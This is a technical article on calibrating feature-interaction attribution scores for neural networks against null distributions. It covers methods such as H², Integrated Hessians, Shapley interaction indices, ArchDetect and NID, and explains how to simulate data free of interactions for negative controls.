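# Null calibration for feature-interaction attributions in neural networks

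## What a feature interaction is, and why its score needs a null distribution

Attribution methods help explain a neural network's output by assigning each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a patient's age, a short pattern in a DNA sequence) a number for its influence on that output. An interaction attribution assigns a number to two or more features together. This interaction score represents what the features contribute jointly beyond what each contributes alone. Interaction scores are rarely zero, even for features that do not interact. Null calibration therefore judges a score by comparing it with the scores that the same method produces when there is no interaction.

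People mostly want such scores so they can learn something from a network besides its predictions. Biologists train networks to predict where proteins bind DNA, and take an interaction between two sequence patterns ("motifs") as a sign that two proteins cooperate. *Look at the Loss* (Finkelstein, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) studied how often that sign is false. In motor insurance, analysts can use a flexible model to find candidate interactions and then add the ones they choose to a simpler tariff, as *Beyond Interaction Scores* (Gao and Sun, 2026) describes. A spurious score in these cases leads to a false biological claim or a mispriced policy.

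### Additive effects and the two-by-two contrast

Two features A and B interact in a function if the amount that changing A changes the output depends on the value of B. *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008) uses this definition. If A and B do not interact, the function can be written as a sum of two parts, one without A and one without B. If no features interact, the function is additive, which means its output is a constant plus one term for each feature, called the feature's main effect.

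For two features that are either present or absent, four outputs settle the matter. The two-by-two contrast is

I = f(both) − f(A only) − f(B only) + f(neither).

Suppose a network outputs 10 with neither feature, 14 with A only, 13 with B only and 17 with both. A alone adds 4, B alone adds 3, and the two together add 7, so I = 17 − 14 − 13 + 10 = 0. If the output with both were 20 instead, the joint effect would be 10 while the separate effects would still sum to 7, so I would be 3. A would then add 4 when B is absent and 7 when B is present.

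Finkelstein and colleagues apply this contrast to networks that read DNA. To get the output without a motif, they overwrite the motif with random sequence that does not resemble it and rerun the network. Removing a feature this way, or setting it to a reference value, is called ablation. The choice of replacement can itself change the score.

A combined effect can be larger than each of its parts without any interaction between them. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, give the example of a language model that, relative to a Hindu man, attributes three points more anxiety to a Hindu woman and four points more depression to a Muslim man. If a Muslim woman receives both shifts, she lies five points from the reference (the square root of 3² + 4²), farther than either shift alone would put her, even though the effects only add. According to Rahul and colleagues, many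 published audits of language models flag a group whenever its effect exceeds that of each of its parts, a condition that purely additive effects can meet.

An additive function need not be linear. In a small table from Gao and Sun, the first feature has three levels, and the outputs are 100, 90 and 70 when the second feature is 0, and 120, 110 and 90 when it is 1. The steps between the first feature's levels are unequal, but the table is additive because the second feature adds 20 at every level. If the last output is changed from 90 to 130, the second feature adds 60 at that level, and the table can no longer be written as a sum of main effects.

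The contrast also depends on the scale of the output. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* gives both the additive contrast and a multiplicative one, the ratio f(both) × f(neither) / (f(A only) × f(B only)), which equals 1 when there is no interaction. The outputs 10, 14, 13 and 17 show no interaction on the additive scale, but their ratio is 170/182, or about 0.93. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that if both factors cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of the two scales.

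The choice of scale matters in practice for networks because people often transform the labels before training. Finkelstein and colleagues trained theirs on 2√(x + 3/8), where x is a count, and converted the predictions back to counts before computing the contrast. On the transformed scale, the four additive outputs become 6.44, 7.58, 7.31 and 8.34, with a contrast of about −0.12. A network that fitted these values perfectly would have an interaction in its own output but none in the counts, so a claim that two features interact must specify the scale.

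### From a score to a p-value

Suppose a pair of features has an interaction score of I = 3 in a trained network. The network learned from a finite and usually noisy sample, and it fit some of the noise as well as the pattern. Gao and Sun observe that a fitted model has some interaction on nearly every pair, even when the data contain none. A nonzero score is therefore almost no evidence of an interaction in the data. A score of 3 is remarkable if pairs without an interaction in the data score between −0.5 and 0.5, but ordinary if they score between −5 and 5.

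The spread of the score in the absence of an interaction is its null distribution. A p-value locates the observed score within it: it is the probability, supposing there is no interaction, of a score at least as extreme as the observed one. In practice one has a finite number w of null scores, of which b reach or exceed the observed score, and the p-value is

p = (b + 1)/(w + 1).

With 99 null scores, four of which reach 3, this gives 5/100, or 0.05. The added 1 counts the observed score as another null draw, as it would be if the null hypothesis were true. The formula comes from permutation tests, where the null data are random rearrangements of the real data. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves it valid under stated conditions on how the rearrangements are drawn.

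Many software packages report b/w instead, which is zero whenever no null score reaches the observed one. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2016) shows that this understates most published permutation p-values by about 1/w and often raises the rate of false positives. Even a correct p-value is easily misread as the probability that the pair has no interaction, which *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* counts among the more severe and widespread errors.

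A test is calibrated when its actual false positive rate is no higher than the stated rate. Calibration depends on what the null removes. A shuffle null scrambles the inputs or labels, which destroys the main effects as well as the interactions, so a comparison with it tests whether the features matter at all. An additive null removes only the interactions and keeps every main effect.

Researchers check the whole procedure with controls. A negative control is a case built without the claimed effect, so the method should find nothing there. In epidemiology, *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework which requires that the control variable have no causal link to the exposure or outcome under study, and that it share the sources of bias that could produce a false link. The second requirement also applies to networks. A pair of features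 with no main effects is a poor negative control for a pair with large ones, because the network has fewer chances to make the same errors. The paper also describes a framework in which analysts use the estimates from many negative controls as an empirical null distribution. The original publication of that framework used 37 controls in one application and 67 in another.

A method that always returned zero would pass every negative control, so a positive control with a built-in interaction is also needed. Finkelstein and colleagues built both controls from the same simulated DNA sequences. For each sequence, they summed the binding strengths of two motifs into a quantity q, then generated a label with an expected count of 100q for the negative control and another with an expected count of 60q^(3/2) for the positive control. If q is 0 with neither motif, 1 with either one and 2 with both,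 the negative control gives I = 200 − 100 − 100 + 0 = 0 and the positive control gives I ≈ 170 − 60 − 60 + 0 = 50. Because the sequences are the same, a difference in the scores must come from the labels or the training.

### Many pairs at once

A network with p features has p(p − 1)/2 feature pairs, which is 1,225 pairs for 50 features. If no pairs interact, a calibrated test at the 5% level flags about 61 of them by chance. If three pairs interact and the test detects all three, it flags about 64 pairs in total, of which about 95% are false positives.

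The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all the tests. For k independent tests at level α, each with no real effect, it is 1 − (1 − α)^k. *A Guideline to Univariate Statistical Analysis for LC/MS-Based Untargeted Metabolomics-Derived Data* gives this formula for metabolomics, a field with thousands of simultaneous tests. For 1,225 tests at the 5% level, the result differs from 1 only in the 28th decimal place. Scores from a single network are not independent because they share its weights, so one run may produce many false positives and the next only a few, but the expected number is still 61.

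The Bonferroni correction holds the family-wise error rate at 5% under any dependence among the tests by dividing the level by the number of tests, which here gives a threshold of 0.05/1,225, or about 0.00004. With w null scores, the p-value cannot fall below 1/(w + 1), so at least 24,499 null scores are needed before any pair can pass. When each null score requires training a new model, few people have the computing resources for that. Gao and Sun calculated that, under a more lenient criterion, keeping three pairs out of 1,225 would take about 63,000 refits, or about five days on one graphics processor for the small tree models they used.

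*Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) proposed the false discovery rate as an alternative to the family-wise error rate. The false discovery proportion is the share of reported interactions that are false in one run, or zero if none are reported, and the false discovery rate is its expected value. A list of 20 pairs with one false entry has a proportion of 5%, which a researcher looking for candidates may accept. When no pair interacts, every reported interaction is false, so the proportion is 1 whenever anything is reported, and the two rates are equal. Otherwise, the false discovery rate is smaller.

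### Three questions about one score

People use a score with a small p-value to try to answer three separate questions: whether the process that generated the data contains the interaction, whether the fitted network computes it, and whether the score correctly measures the network's interaction.

The answers can differ even in a tiny case. Gao and Sun describe a decision tree that fits an additive function but uses the second feature only where the first takes one of its two values. With the numbers from above, such a model averages the outputs 10 and 13 wherever A is absent:

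| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generating function | 10 | 14 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Fitted model | 11.5 | 14 | 11.5 | 17 | 3 |

The network 11.5 + 2.5A + 3 × max(0, A + B − 1), which has a single hidden unit, produces the same second row when A and B are 0 or 1. It has an interaction of 3, while the generating function has none. Suppose the score is the mixed second derivative, which measures how the slope in A changes with B. The network's output consists of two planes that meet at a fold, so this derivative is zero everywhere except on the fold. The score of 0 misses the network's interaction, although it happens to match the generating function.

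A tree of that shape makes the same error on every fresh sample, so the 3 is not due to noise, and retraining would return it each time. An additive null built by refitting the same kind of model to artificial additive data would reveal the error, because those refits would show similar scores.

High accuracy also does not guarantee that a model has the same interactions as the function that generated the data. Friedman and Popescu warn that when features are strongly correlated, a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that the generating function lacks, because it can express a curved effect of one variable through combinations with its near-copies. Conversely, an accurate model can lack interactions that the generating function contains. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images whose labels depended on objects at both the centre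 and the edge. The network reached 100% training accuracy using only the objects at the edge, so it could not compute any interaction involving the centre, whatever the labelling rule contained. Zhang and colleagues concluded that knowing how the data were generated does not show what a trained network uses, and they set the weights of their test networks by hand.

Which answer matters depends on the purpose. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue this for single-feature attributions in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They compared two ways of computing these attributions and found that one performed better in credit risk modelling and the other in biological discovery. The point applies more strongly to interactions, because a network has more ways to reach the right output through the wrong combination of features.

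Features can also lie inside the network. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes attribution to input features from attribution to a model's components, and work on internal features belongs to the second kind. An internal feature is either a direction in the network's activations, which are the numbers its intermediate layers compute, or a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a second model trained to rewrite those activations as a sum of a few units from a large dictionary. The same contrast I can be computed for two SAE units from the network's outputs with neither unit ablated, each ablated alone, and both ablated. But the data contain no labelled column for an SAE unit, so it is much harder to build a case where two units are known not to interact.

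## How interaction scores are computed, and when they are nonzero without an interaction

The two-by-two contrast uses only four outputs, but most networks have many features with many possible values, and the contrast for A and B can depend on the values of the other features. To handle this, some interaction scores average the network's outputs, others use its derivatives, and one uses only its weights. This choice determines whether an additive network gets a score of zero.

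### Friedman's H²

Friedman and Popescu's H² measures a pair's interaction over a whole dataset. To compute it for features j and k, one sets them to the values a and b in every row of the data, leaves the rest of each row unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for many values of a and b gives a table F(a, b), the pair's partial-dependence surface. Subtracting from each cell the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adding back the overall mean, removes the main effects and leaves a residual table. Then

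H² = Δ/(M + Δ),

where Δ is the mean square of the residual table, and M is the variance of the row means plus the variance of the column means. Gao and Sun call Δ the interaction energy and prove that M + Δ is the total variance of the surface. H² is therefore the share of the surface's variation that is not additive. They compute it on a grid of feature values, whereas Friedman and Popescu used the data points.

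The earlier table has outputs 100, 90 and 70 in one column and 120, 110 and 130 in the other. If every cell has equal weight, M is 300 and Δ is 88.9, so H² is about 0.23. If the 130 were 90, every residual would be zero, and so would H². The residuals and H² are also zero for any other additive model, even if its main effects are highly curved.

H² can also miss an interaction because it averages over the other features. If f = x1x2x3 and x3 is 1 and −1 equally often, the surface for x1 and x2 averages to zero in every cell, although the two features interact in every row.

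### Integrated Hessians

Integrated Hessians gives a score for a single input x relative to a baseline x′, a reference input that represents a lack of information. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, built it from integrated gradients, a method for single features that accumulates the network's slope along the straight line from x′ to x. Each feature's attribution is itself a function of the input, so they applied the method to it a second time to find how much feature j contributes to the attribution of feature i. For two different features, the result is

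Γij = (xi − x′i)(xj − x′j) ∫∫ st · ∂²f(x′ + st(x − x′))/∂xi∂xj ds dt,

where s and t run from 0 to 1. The mixed second derivative of an additive function is zero everywhere, so Γij is zero too.

The score and the contrast are on different scales. For f = x1x2 with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the contrast is 1 but Γ12 is 1/4. The method also gives each feature a score with itself, and all the scores add up to the change in output between baseline and input. Here the change of 1 splits equally among Γ11, Γ12, Γ21 and Γ22. Janizek and colleagues interpret Γ11 as the main effect of x1, but here it is 1/4 even though changing x1 alone from the baseline does not change the output.

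Integrating along a path helps where the network's output is flat at the data points. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on the XOR function, which is high when exactly one of two binary features is on. The second derivatives at all four inputs were zero, so a score based on them alone would miss the interaction. Integrated Hessians gave the pair a score of −5.48 when both features were on.

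Many networks use the activation function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). As in the earlier example with the fold, the formula would find no interactions in them. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU in the trained network with the smooth function

softplus(z) = log(1 + e^(βz))/β,

which approaches ReLU as β grows. The network needs no retraining. A small β changes the function more, while a large β makes its bends sharper and the integral harder to approximate. For a network with one layer, they prove that the number of evaluation points needed for a given accuracy grows at most with β².

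### Shapley interaction indices

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's payoff among its players. For a network, the players are features and the payoff is the output. Let F(T) be the output when only the features in a set T are present. If T contains neither i nor j, the two-by-two contrast for features i and j with T present is F(T ∪ {i, j}) − F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T ∪ {j}) + F(T).

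Two indices average this contrast over all sets T that contain neither i nor j, but with different weights. If there are n features and T contains t of them, the older Shapley interaction index gives the contrast the weight t!(n − t − 2)!/(n − 1)!. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, proposed the weight 2/n divided by the binomial coefficient n − 1 choose t. This is the probability that, when the features are put in random order, T is the set of features that come before both i and j.

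With two features, both indices equal the contrast I. With three, the Shapley interaction index gives weight 1/2 to the contrast without the third feature and 1/2 to the contrast with it, while the Shapley-Taylor index gives them 2/3 and 1/3. Suppose a network outputs 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise. Each pair has a contrast of 0 without the third feature and 1 with it. The Shapley interaction index gives each pair 1/2, so the three pairs add up to 1.5 even though the output rises by only 1. The Shapley-Taylor index, which Dhamdhere and colleagues designed so that the scores add up to the change in output, gives each pair 1/3, for a total of 1. Under either index, a pair's score can come entirely from an interaction among three features.

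An additive network's interaction score depends on how absent features are represented. Dhamdhere and colleagues replace an absent feature with a fixed value, such as a zero vector for a word or the feature's average in the training data. Adding j then changes an additive network's output by the same amount whether or not i is present, so every contrast is zero. The number of sets T doubles with each extra feature, so people usually sample orderings instead of computing the full sum. Sampling can't create a false interaction in this case, because every term in the sum is zero.

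### ArchDetect

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduces ArchDetect, which avoids the long sum by using only two settings of the other features. It computes the contrast once with those features at their values in the input x and once with them at their baseline values. It divides each contrast by the product of the distances that features i and j move from the baseline, squares the result, and averages the two squares. An additive network scores exactly zero. Because ArchDetect needs no derivatives, it works on ReLU networks without replacing ReLU with softplus.

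ArchDetect relies on the assumption that interactions among more than three features do not depend on mixing input and baseline values. If this fails, it can miss an interaction. For f = x1x2x3(1 − x4), with an input of all ones and a baseline of all zeros, x1 and x2 interact only when x3 is 1 and x4 is 0. ArchDetect tests the pair only with x3 and x4 both 1 or both 0, so the score is zero.

The same paper contains a second measure, ArchAttribute, which is easy to confuse with an interaction score. It equals the output with a group of features at their input values and the rest at baseline, minus the output with all features at baseline. For the additive outputs 10, 14, 13 and 17 used earlier, ArchAttribute gives the pair 17 − 10 = 7, the sum of the two main effects, so a large value is not evidence of an interaction. Janizek and colleagues note that ArchAttribute measures a group's total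 contribution, while their own method measures departure from additivity.

### A weight-based score for an additive network

Neural Interaction Detection (NID) uses no inputs or outputs. Tsang, Cheng and Liu (2017), in *Detecting Statistical Interactions From Neural Network Weights*, observed that two features can interact in a feedforward network only if both have a path to some common hidden unit. They score a pair by how strongly the units of the first hidden layer connect to both features:

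NID(i, j) = Σ over units u of z(u) × min(|w(u, i)|, |w(u, j)|).

Here w(u, i) is the weight from feature i to unit u. The factor z(u) bounds how strongly the unit can affect the output. The absolute values of the weights are multiplied along each path from the unit to the output, and z(u) is the sum of these products. The score uses the minimum rather than another average because the minimum recovered the most interactions in simulations. A calculation for a single ReLU unit without a bias term also supports this choice, since the best quadratic approximation has an interaction coefficient roughly proportional to the smaller weight.

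The NID formula leaves out the bias, which determines where a unit switches on. For example, suppose a network has one hidden unit, f = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10), and both inputs lie between −5 and 5. The sum inside the ReLU is never negative, so the network computes x1 + x2 + 10 over the whole range, which is additive. Both input weights and the output weight are 1, so NID gives the pair a score of 1 × min(1, 1) = 1. ReLU(x1 + x2) has the same weights and therefore the same score, but its features do interact, because the unit switches off when their sum is negative.

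The other scores differ between these two networks when calculated with input (5, 5) and baseline (−5, −5). For H², the features take all values between −5 and 5 with equal weight.

| Score | ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10), additive | ReLU(x1 + x2), not additive |
|---|---|---|
| Both Shapley indices | 0 | 10 |
| ArchDetect | 0 | 0.01 |
| H² | 0 | 0.20 |
| Integrated Hessians, β = 10 | 0.08 | 1.73 |
| NID | 1 | 1 |

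The scores are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a row. The 0.08 for Integrated Hessians comes from replacing the ReLU with softplus. At the baseline, the sum inside the ReLU is zero, where the softplus curve still bends. With β = 1 the score would be 0.41, and it approaches zero as β grows. If the baseline is (0, 0), the path to (5, 5) stays far from the bend and the score is practically zero.

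The baseline also matters for networks whose features do interact. With (0, 0) as the baseline, ArchDetect and the Shapley indices give ReLU(x1 + x2) a score of 0 at the input (5, 5), because the unit stays on at all four points in the contrast. That score is correct for those four points, but x1 and x2 do interact elsewhere.

Tsang and colleagues acknowledged in their 2017 paper that shared units do not always create interactions, and gave the example

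ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2) = x1 + x2,

here with both weights set to 1. It is additive for all inputs, but its NID score is 2. They considered such exact cancellation highly unlikely in a trained network. The example with the bias requires no such coincidence, since any bias of 10 or more keeps the unit on throughout the range.

A network can also compute x1 + x2 with a separate pair of units for each feature, which gives an NID score of 0. Janizek and colleagues object to NID because two networks can compute the same function with very different first layers. The score can even be arbitrarily large. Multiplying the output weights of the two shared units by 100 and subtracting the excess 99(x1 + x2) with single-feature units leaves the function unchanged but makes the score 200.

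NID can still rank pairs well. Across ten simulated functions, Tsang and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.92, where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen interacting pair outranks a randomly chosen non-interacting one. A rule-based model with Friedman and Popescu's statistic averaged 0.76. But AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 1 to every score would leave it unchanged. A pair without an interaction can therefore score far from zero even when the AUC is high.

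Main effects can make the ranking worse too. Tsang and colleagues found that an ordinary network modelled some main effects through units shared with other features, which raised the scores of pairs that do not interact. They added a small separate network for each feature to absorb its main effect. This raised the AUC from 0.85 to 0.996 on one function, but lowered it from 0.98 to 0.70 on another, where the separate networks absorbed part of a true three-way interaction.

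### Correlated features and conditional expectations

One can average the network's output over the values an absent feature tends to take, given the features that are present, instead of replacing the absent feature with a fixed value. F(T) is then a conditional expectation. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it can produce a nonzero interaction score for an additive network.

Let f = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are standard normal variables with correlation r. If only x1 is known, the expected value of x2 is r·x1, so the expected output is (1 + r)x1. If only x2 is known, it is (1 + r)x2. With neither known it is 0, and with both known it is x1 + x2. The contrast is

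I = (x1 + x2) − (1 + r)x1 − (1 + r)x2 + 0 = −r(x1 + x2).

At x1 = x2 = 1 with r = 0.9, each feature alone gives 1.9 and both together give 2, so I = 2 − 1.9 − 1.9 = −1.8. The score is negative because each feature already carries most of the information in the other. The score measures this overlap in the data, and the network contributes only its main effects.

The interaction score can be nonzero even when the network uses only one of the two features. For f = x1, the expected output given x2 alone is r·x2, so the contrast is −r·x2. With r = 0.9, the pair gets a score of −0.9 at x2 = 1.

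Setting the features independently removes the problem. If an absent x2 takes values from its overall distribution, whatever the value of x1, its average is 0. Then x1 alone gives x1, x2 alone gives x2, and the contrast is x1 + x2 − x1 − x2 = 0. The same argument works for any additive function and any correlation. H² is also 0 in these cases, because its surface combines every value of one feature with every value of the other.

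Setting features independently can produce inputs unlike any in the training data. With r = 0.9, the difference x1 − x2 has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the input (2, −2) has a difference about nine standard deviations from the mean. The training data contain no such inputs and do little to determine the network's output there. The score can therefore reflect an interaction that the network computes but that never affects a prediction on real data. Chen and colleagues discuss the same choice for single features, as one between being true to the model and being true to the data.

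The conditional version also appears outside the Shapley literature. *ORACLE* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a pair's target interaction as the expected output given both features, minus the overall mean and the two main effects. Each main effect is computed from the expected output given one feature. In the example, the target interaction is again −r(x1 + x2). Its root mean square, which *ORACLE* uses as the interaction strength, is 1.75 for r = 0.9, compared with a standard deviation of 1.95 for the network's entire output.

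Kim and colleagues state that under mild conditions, this definition agrees with an orthogonal decomposition into main effects and interactions. The two disagree when features are correlated, because the definition gives x1 + x2 a nonzero interaction even though it is a sum of main effects. Their estimation procedure is less prone to this error than their definition because it fits tables of main effects and interactions together by least squares. With a fine grid and data in every cell, it would assign almost all of x1 + x2 to the main effects.

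### How H² ranks weak surfaces above strong interactions

H² divides by the total variation of a pair's surface so that pairs on different scales become comparable. The division removes information about size. Gao and Sun illustrate this with four independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and the generating function 10x1 + x1x2. Suppose the fitted model is

10x1 + x1x2 + εx3x4,

where ε is a small error. For the true pair, Δ = 1 and M = 100, so H² = 1/101. For x3 and x4, which have no main effects, Δ = ε² and M = 0, so H² = 1 for any nonzero ε. The false pair gets the highest possible score even if ε is a millionth.

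Increasing the main effect of x1 from 10 to 20 would reduce the true pair's H² to 1/401 without changing the interaction. Gao and Sun prove that if one pair has more interaction energy than another, H² ranks it lower exactly when its ratio M/Δ is larger.

To measure how often this happens, they also fitted XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees, to 10,000 rows from each of twelve functions with known interactions, and repeated this with 32 random seeds. Ranking feature pairs by H² put 48% of the true pairs in the top 15 (a Recall@15 of 0.48). Ranking the pairs in the same models by Δ, which leaves out the division, raised this to 88%.

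Comparing each true pair with each false pair in 96 of these runs gave 353,744 comparisons. Energy correctly ranked the true pair higher in 99.4% of them, and H² reversed the order in 7.5% of those correctly ranked comparisons. Of the false pairs in the top 15 by H², 88% consisted of two features with no effect on the label. In one run with 435 pairs, the ten true pairs had the ten largest energies, but only five of them were in the top 15 by H². The other ten were pairs of irrelevant features whose energies were four to five orders of magnitude below that of the weakest true pair.

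Gao and Sun rank by energy as a step in their own selection method, and they measured H² only on tree models. The gap may differ in size for neural networks, but the condition for a reversal is arithmetic and holds for any model. Their comparison on a neural network with softplus activations did not include H². In that comparison, Recall@15 was 0.95 for the energy, 0.94 for Integrated Hessians and 0.67 for NID.

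Without the division, the energy is in squared units of the output, so a value of 0.01 may be large in one application and negligible in another. This does not affect rankings within one model, but comparing models requires a common scale.

### Absolute values and squares

Integrated Hessians and ArchDetect score one input at a time, so a claim about a whole dataset requires averaging. Cui, Marttinen and Kaski analyse this averaging for the mixed second derivative in *Learning Global Pairwise Interactions with Bayesian Neural Networks*. One can take the absolute value before or after averaging over the data.

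Suppose two features do not interact in the data, but noise in the fit makes their mixed derivative 0.2 at half of the points and −0.2 at the other half. The average absolute value is 0.2, while the signed average is 0. The signed average can also be 0 when features do interact. For example, the mixed derivative of f = x1²x2 is 2x1. If x1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the signed average is 0 and the average absolute value is 1.

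Cui and colleagues compromise by dividing the data into clusters, averaging the signed values within each cluster, and then averaging the absolute values of those averages. In the example of x1²x2, two clusters that separate negative from positive x1 give the full value of 1. With more clusters, the method detects more interactions but averages out less noise.

ArchDetect squares its contrasts, which has a similar effect. If noise produces contrasts of 0.5 and −0.5 in its two settings, and both features move a distance of 1 from the baseline, the score is 0.25, although the contrasts average to zero. A score that cannot be negative has a positive average whenever there is any noise, so testing whether its average exceeds zero is almost uninformative.

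### Errors that remain with unlimited data

The noise in the last examples usually shrinks as the training set grows and the network fits the generating function more closely, but the other errors do not. The value −1.8 for the correlated features follows from the exact function and distribution, so more data would only narrow the confidence interval around −1.8 and make a test against zero reject more strongly. NID gives ReLU(x1 + x2 + 10) a score of 1 however many inputs one collects, because it uses none of them. In Gao and Sun's example, the fitted model converges to the generating function as ε shrinks, but H² for the false pair stays at 1 until ε is exactly zero.

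These values are properties of the scores. Cui and colleagues similarly criticize NID for mixing errors in the fitted network with errors in reading interactions from that network, so a more accurate network does not guarantee more accurate interactions.

Zero is therefore often the wrong reference value, and the right one depends on the features. In the conditional example, the additive function x1 + x2 scores −1.8 at r = 0.9 but −1.0 at r = 0.5, and doubling both main effects doubles the score. A null distribution has to preserve both the correlations and the main effects to reproduce these values. Shuffling each feature separately removes the correlation, and shuffling the labels removes the main effects. Either null centres on zero, which makes an additive network's score of −1.8 look like strong evidence of an interaction.

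## How to simulate data in which interaction is known to be absent

Nobody knows for certain which features interact in a real dataset, so researchers who want to see how an interaction score behaves without interactions have to generate the labels themselves. They choose the generating function, the rule that turns features into labels, and leave interactions out of it. It is hard to do this while preserving the conditions that would cause a method to make errors on real data.

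### Additive formulas

The simplest way is to draw features at random, add up one term per feature, and add noise. Gao and Sun drew 20,000 rows of independent standard normal features and computed the label

y = sin(x6) + 0.5x7² + 0.5x8 + noise,

with a standard deviation of 0.25 for the noise. The three terms together have a standard deviation of about 1.09, so noise makes up only about 5% of the label's variance. In the largest version there are 50 features, 47 of which have no effect. Two of the terms are curved, which makes the test harder, because a flexible model that fits a curve imperfectly can spread the error over a pair of features.

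The positive control adds 1.5x0x1 + x2x3 + 0.75x4x5 to the same formula. Gao and Sun also built an additive design with correlated features, in which x0, x1 and x4 have main effects, and x2 and x3 are noisy copies of x0 and x1 with a correlation of 0.9.

### Planted motifs

The DNA simulation of Finkelstein and colleagues also uses a sum, but its features are patterns in a sequence. It has 100,000 sequences of 100 letters each. A quarter of the sequences contain a planted motif for the protein GATA1, a quarter contain one for TAL1, a quarter contain both, and a quarter contain neither. At every position, a formula converts the match between the letters and each motif into a binding probability, and the sum of these probabilities is the quantity q from the earlier example. The label is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean 100q, so when the expected count is 100, its standard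 deviation is 10.

Random letters can resemble a motif by chance, but these matches add to q like any others and create no interaction. Two planted motifs that lie close together can create an interaction, because the letters where they meet may form another weak match that depends on both motifs. Finkelstein and colleagues therefore scored only pairs separated by at least the length of the longer motif. They also required both motifs to match strongly, which left 7,971 pairs in the 50,000 test sequences.

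These data are additive in the motifs, but letters within a motif interact because the binding probability is an S-shaped function of their summed contributions. A method that scored pairs of letters would be right to report interactions within a motif.

### Genetic simulators

Geneticists have simulators that produce epistasis, the interaction between genetic variants. In *Detecting genetic interactions with visible neural networks*, van Hilten, Melograna and colleagues (2025) used two of these simulators to test NID and other interaction scores.

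The first, GAMETES, produces data in which two variants affect a disease together but neither has an effect on its own. The function x1x2 has this property if each feature is 1 or −1 equally often, since its average is 0 at either value of x1. These data are the reverse of a negative control, because they contain an interaction but no main effects. The largest datasets had 1,000 variants and therefore 499,500 pairs. One pair interacted, and every other pair contained at least one variant unrelated to the disease. Such data can show whether a method finds an interaction when there are no main effects, but not whether it mistakes main effects for an interaction.

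The second simulator, EpiGEN, can add main effects and can use genotypes with realistic correlations between neighbouring variants. Van Hilten and colleagues generated 384 simulations with it, of which 288 had both main effects and interactions and 96 had only interactions. They set the interaction strength to 3, 10 or 100, where 10 means that people with the interacting pair have ten times the risk of people without it. A strength of 1 would leave the risk unchanged, so combining it with main effects should give a negative control.

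### Semi-synthetic data

Invented features usually have simpler correlations and noise than real ones. Semi-synthetic data, which statisticians also call plasmodes, keep the features of an existing dataset and replace only the labels. Rahul and colleagues used this approach to check their audit of language models, in which the models answered questionnaires about 10,000 fictional people. They computed each person's new answer as

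overall mean + a shift for each of the person's attributes + leftover with a random sign.

The shift for an attribute is the mean answer for people who have it, minus the overall mean. The leftover is a person's original answer minus the overall mean and the shifts for their attributes. Suppose the overall mean is 3, attributes A and B have shifts of 0.2 and 0.3, and a person with both originally answered 4.1. The leftover is 0.6. Giving it a random sign makes the new answer either 3.5 + 0.6 = 4.1 or 3.5 − 0.6 = 2.9, with equal probability. If A and B interact in the original answers, people with both attributes tend to have leftovers of the same sign. Random signs make these leftovers average to zero and keep the shifts in place.

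The new answers have no interaction even if the attributes are correlated, but they keep the original main effects only if the attributes are nearly uncorrelated. If A and B are correlated, the shift for A already contains part of the effect of B, and the sum counts that part twice. Rahul and colleagues assigned most attributes independently, so this was a minor problem for them. They also built data from a regression on all attributes at once, which avoids the double counting, and either flipped the signs of the residuals or shuffled them between people. But their test fits the same regression, so the version with group means is a more independent check of the test. For positive controls, they added a fixed amount to the answers for everyone in a few chosen subgroups.

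### Features that matter but do not interact

Two features may fail to interact because their effects are additive or because they have no effect. Finkelstein and colleagues criticize earlier DNA simulations for including only the second case. In those simulations, a network had to distinguish sequences containing motifs for both ELF1 and SIX5 from sequences containing only one of them. Motifs for AP1 and TAL1 appeared at random in both groups. None of the significant interactions involved AP1 or TAL1, but these motifs were irrelevant to the task.

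A score that measures only importance would pass that test. ArchAttribute can be large because of main effects alone, but it would be close to zero for AP1 and TAL1 in an accurate network. In the simulation with GATA1 and TAL1, both motifs are important, and networks trained on it produced large false interactions. Finkelstein and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had studied such a case.

Irrelevant features are still worth including, because some methods falsely detect interactions between them. In Gao and Sun's positive control with 50 features, 820 of the 1,222 non-interacting pairs (67%) consist of two irrelevant features. Such pairs made up 83% of the false positives of a test based on H², because the division in H² inflates their scores. For FAST, a method that adds pair terms to an additive model, 83% of the false positives instead contained one feature with a main effect, because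 the pair term helped fit curvature that the additive model had missed.

Pairs in which both features have main effects are the rarest kind in these designs. The additive formula with 50 features has only three among its 1,225 pairs. Yet when DIAMOND, a selection method that compares features with synthetic copies, used tree models, such pairs made up 96% of its false positives across Gao and Sun's additive data. A method that always reported only these three pairs would have a false positive rate of 0.24% over all pairs and 100% over the pairs that matter most. It is therefore better to report the rate separately for each kind of pair, and to include many pairs with main effects as large as those in the intended application.

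### The output scale

A generating function without interactions on one scale usually has them on another. The Anscombe transform 2√(x + 3/8), which Finkelstein and colleagues applied before training, changes the contrast of the earlier outputs 10, 14, 13 and 17 only from 0 to −0.12. The change is far greater when effects are as large as those in their simulation. The table uses the earlier ideal case, with q = 1 for either motif alone and q = 2 for both.

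| | Neither | Either one alone | Both | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative control, expected count | 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Negative control, transformed | 1.22 | 20.04 | 28.31 | −10.5 |
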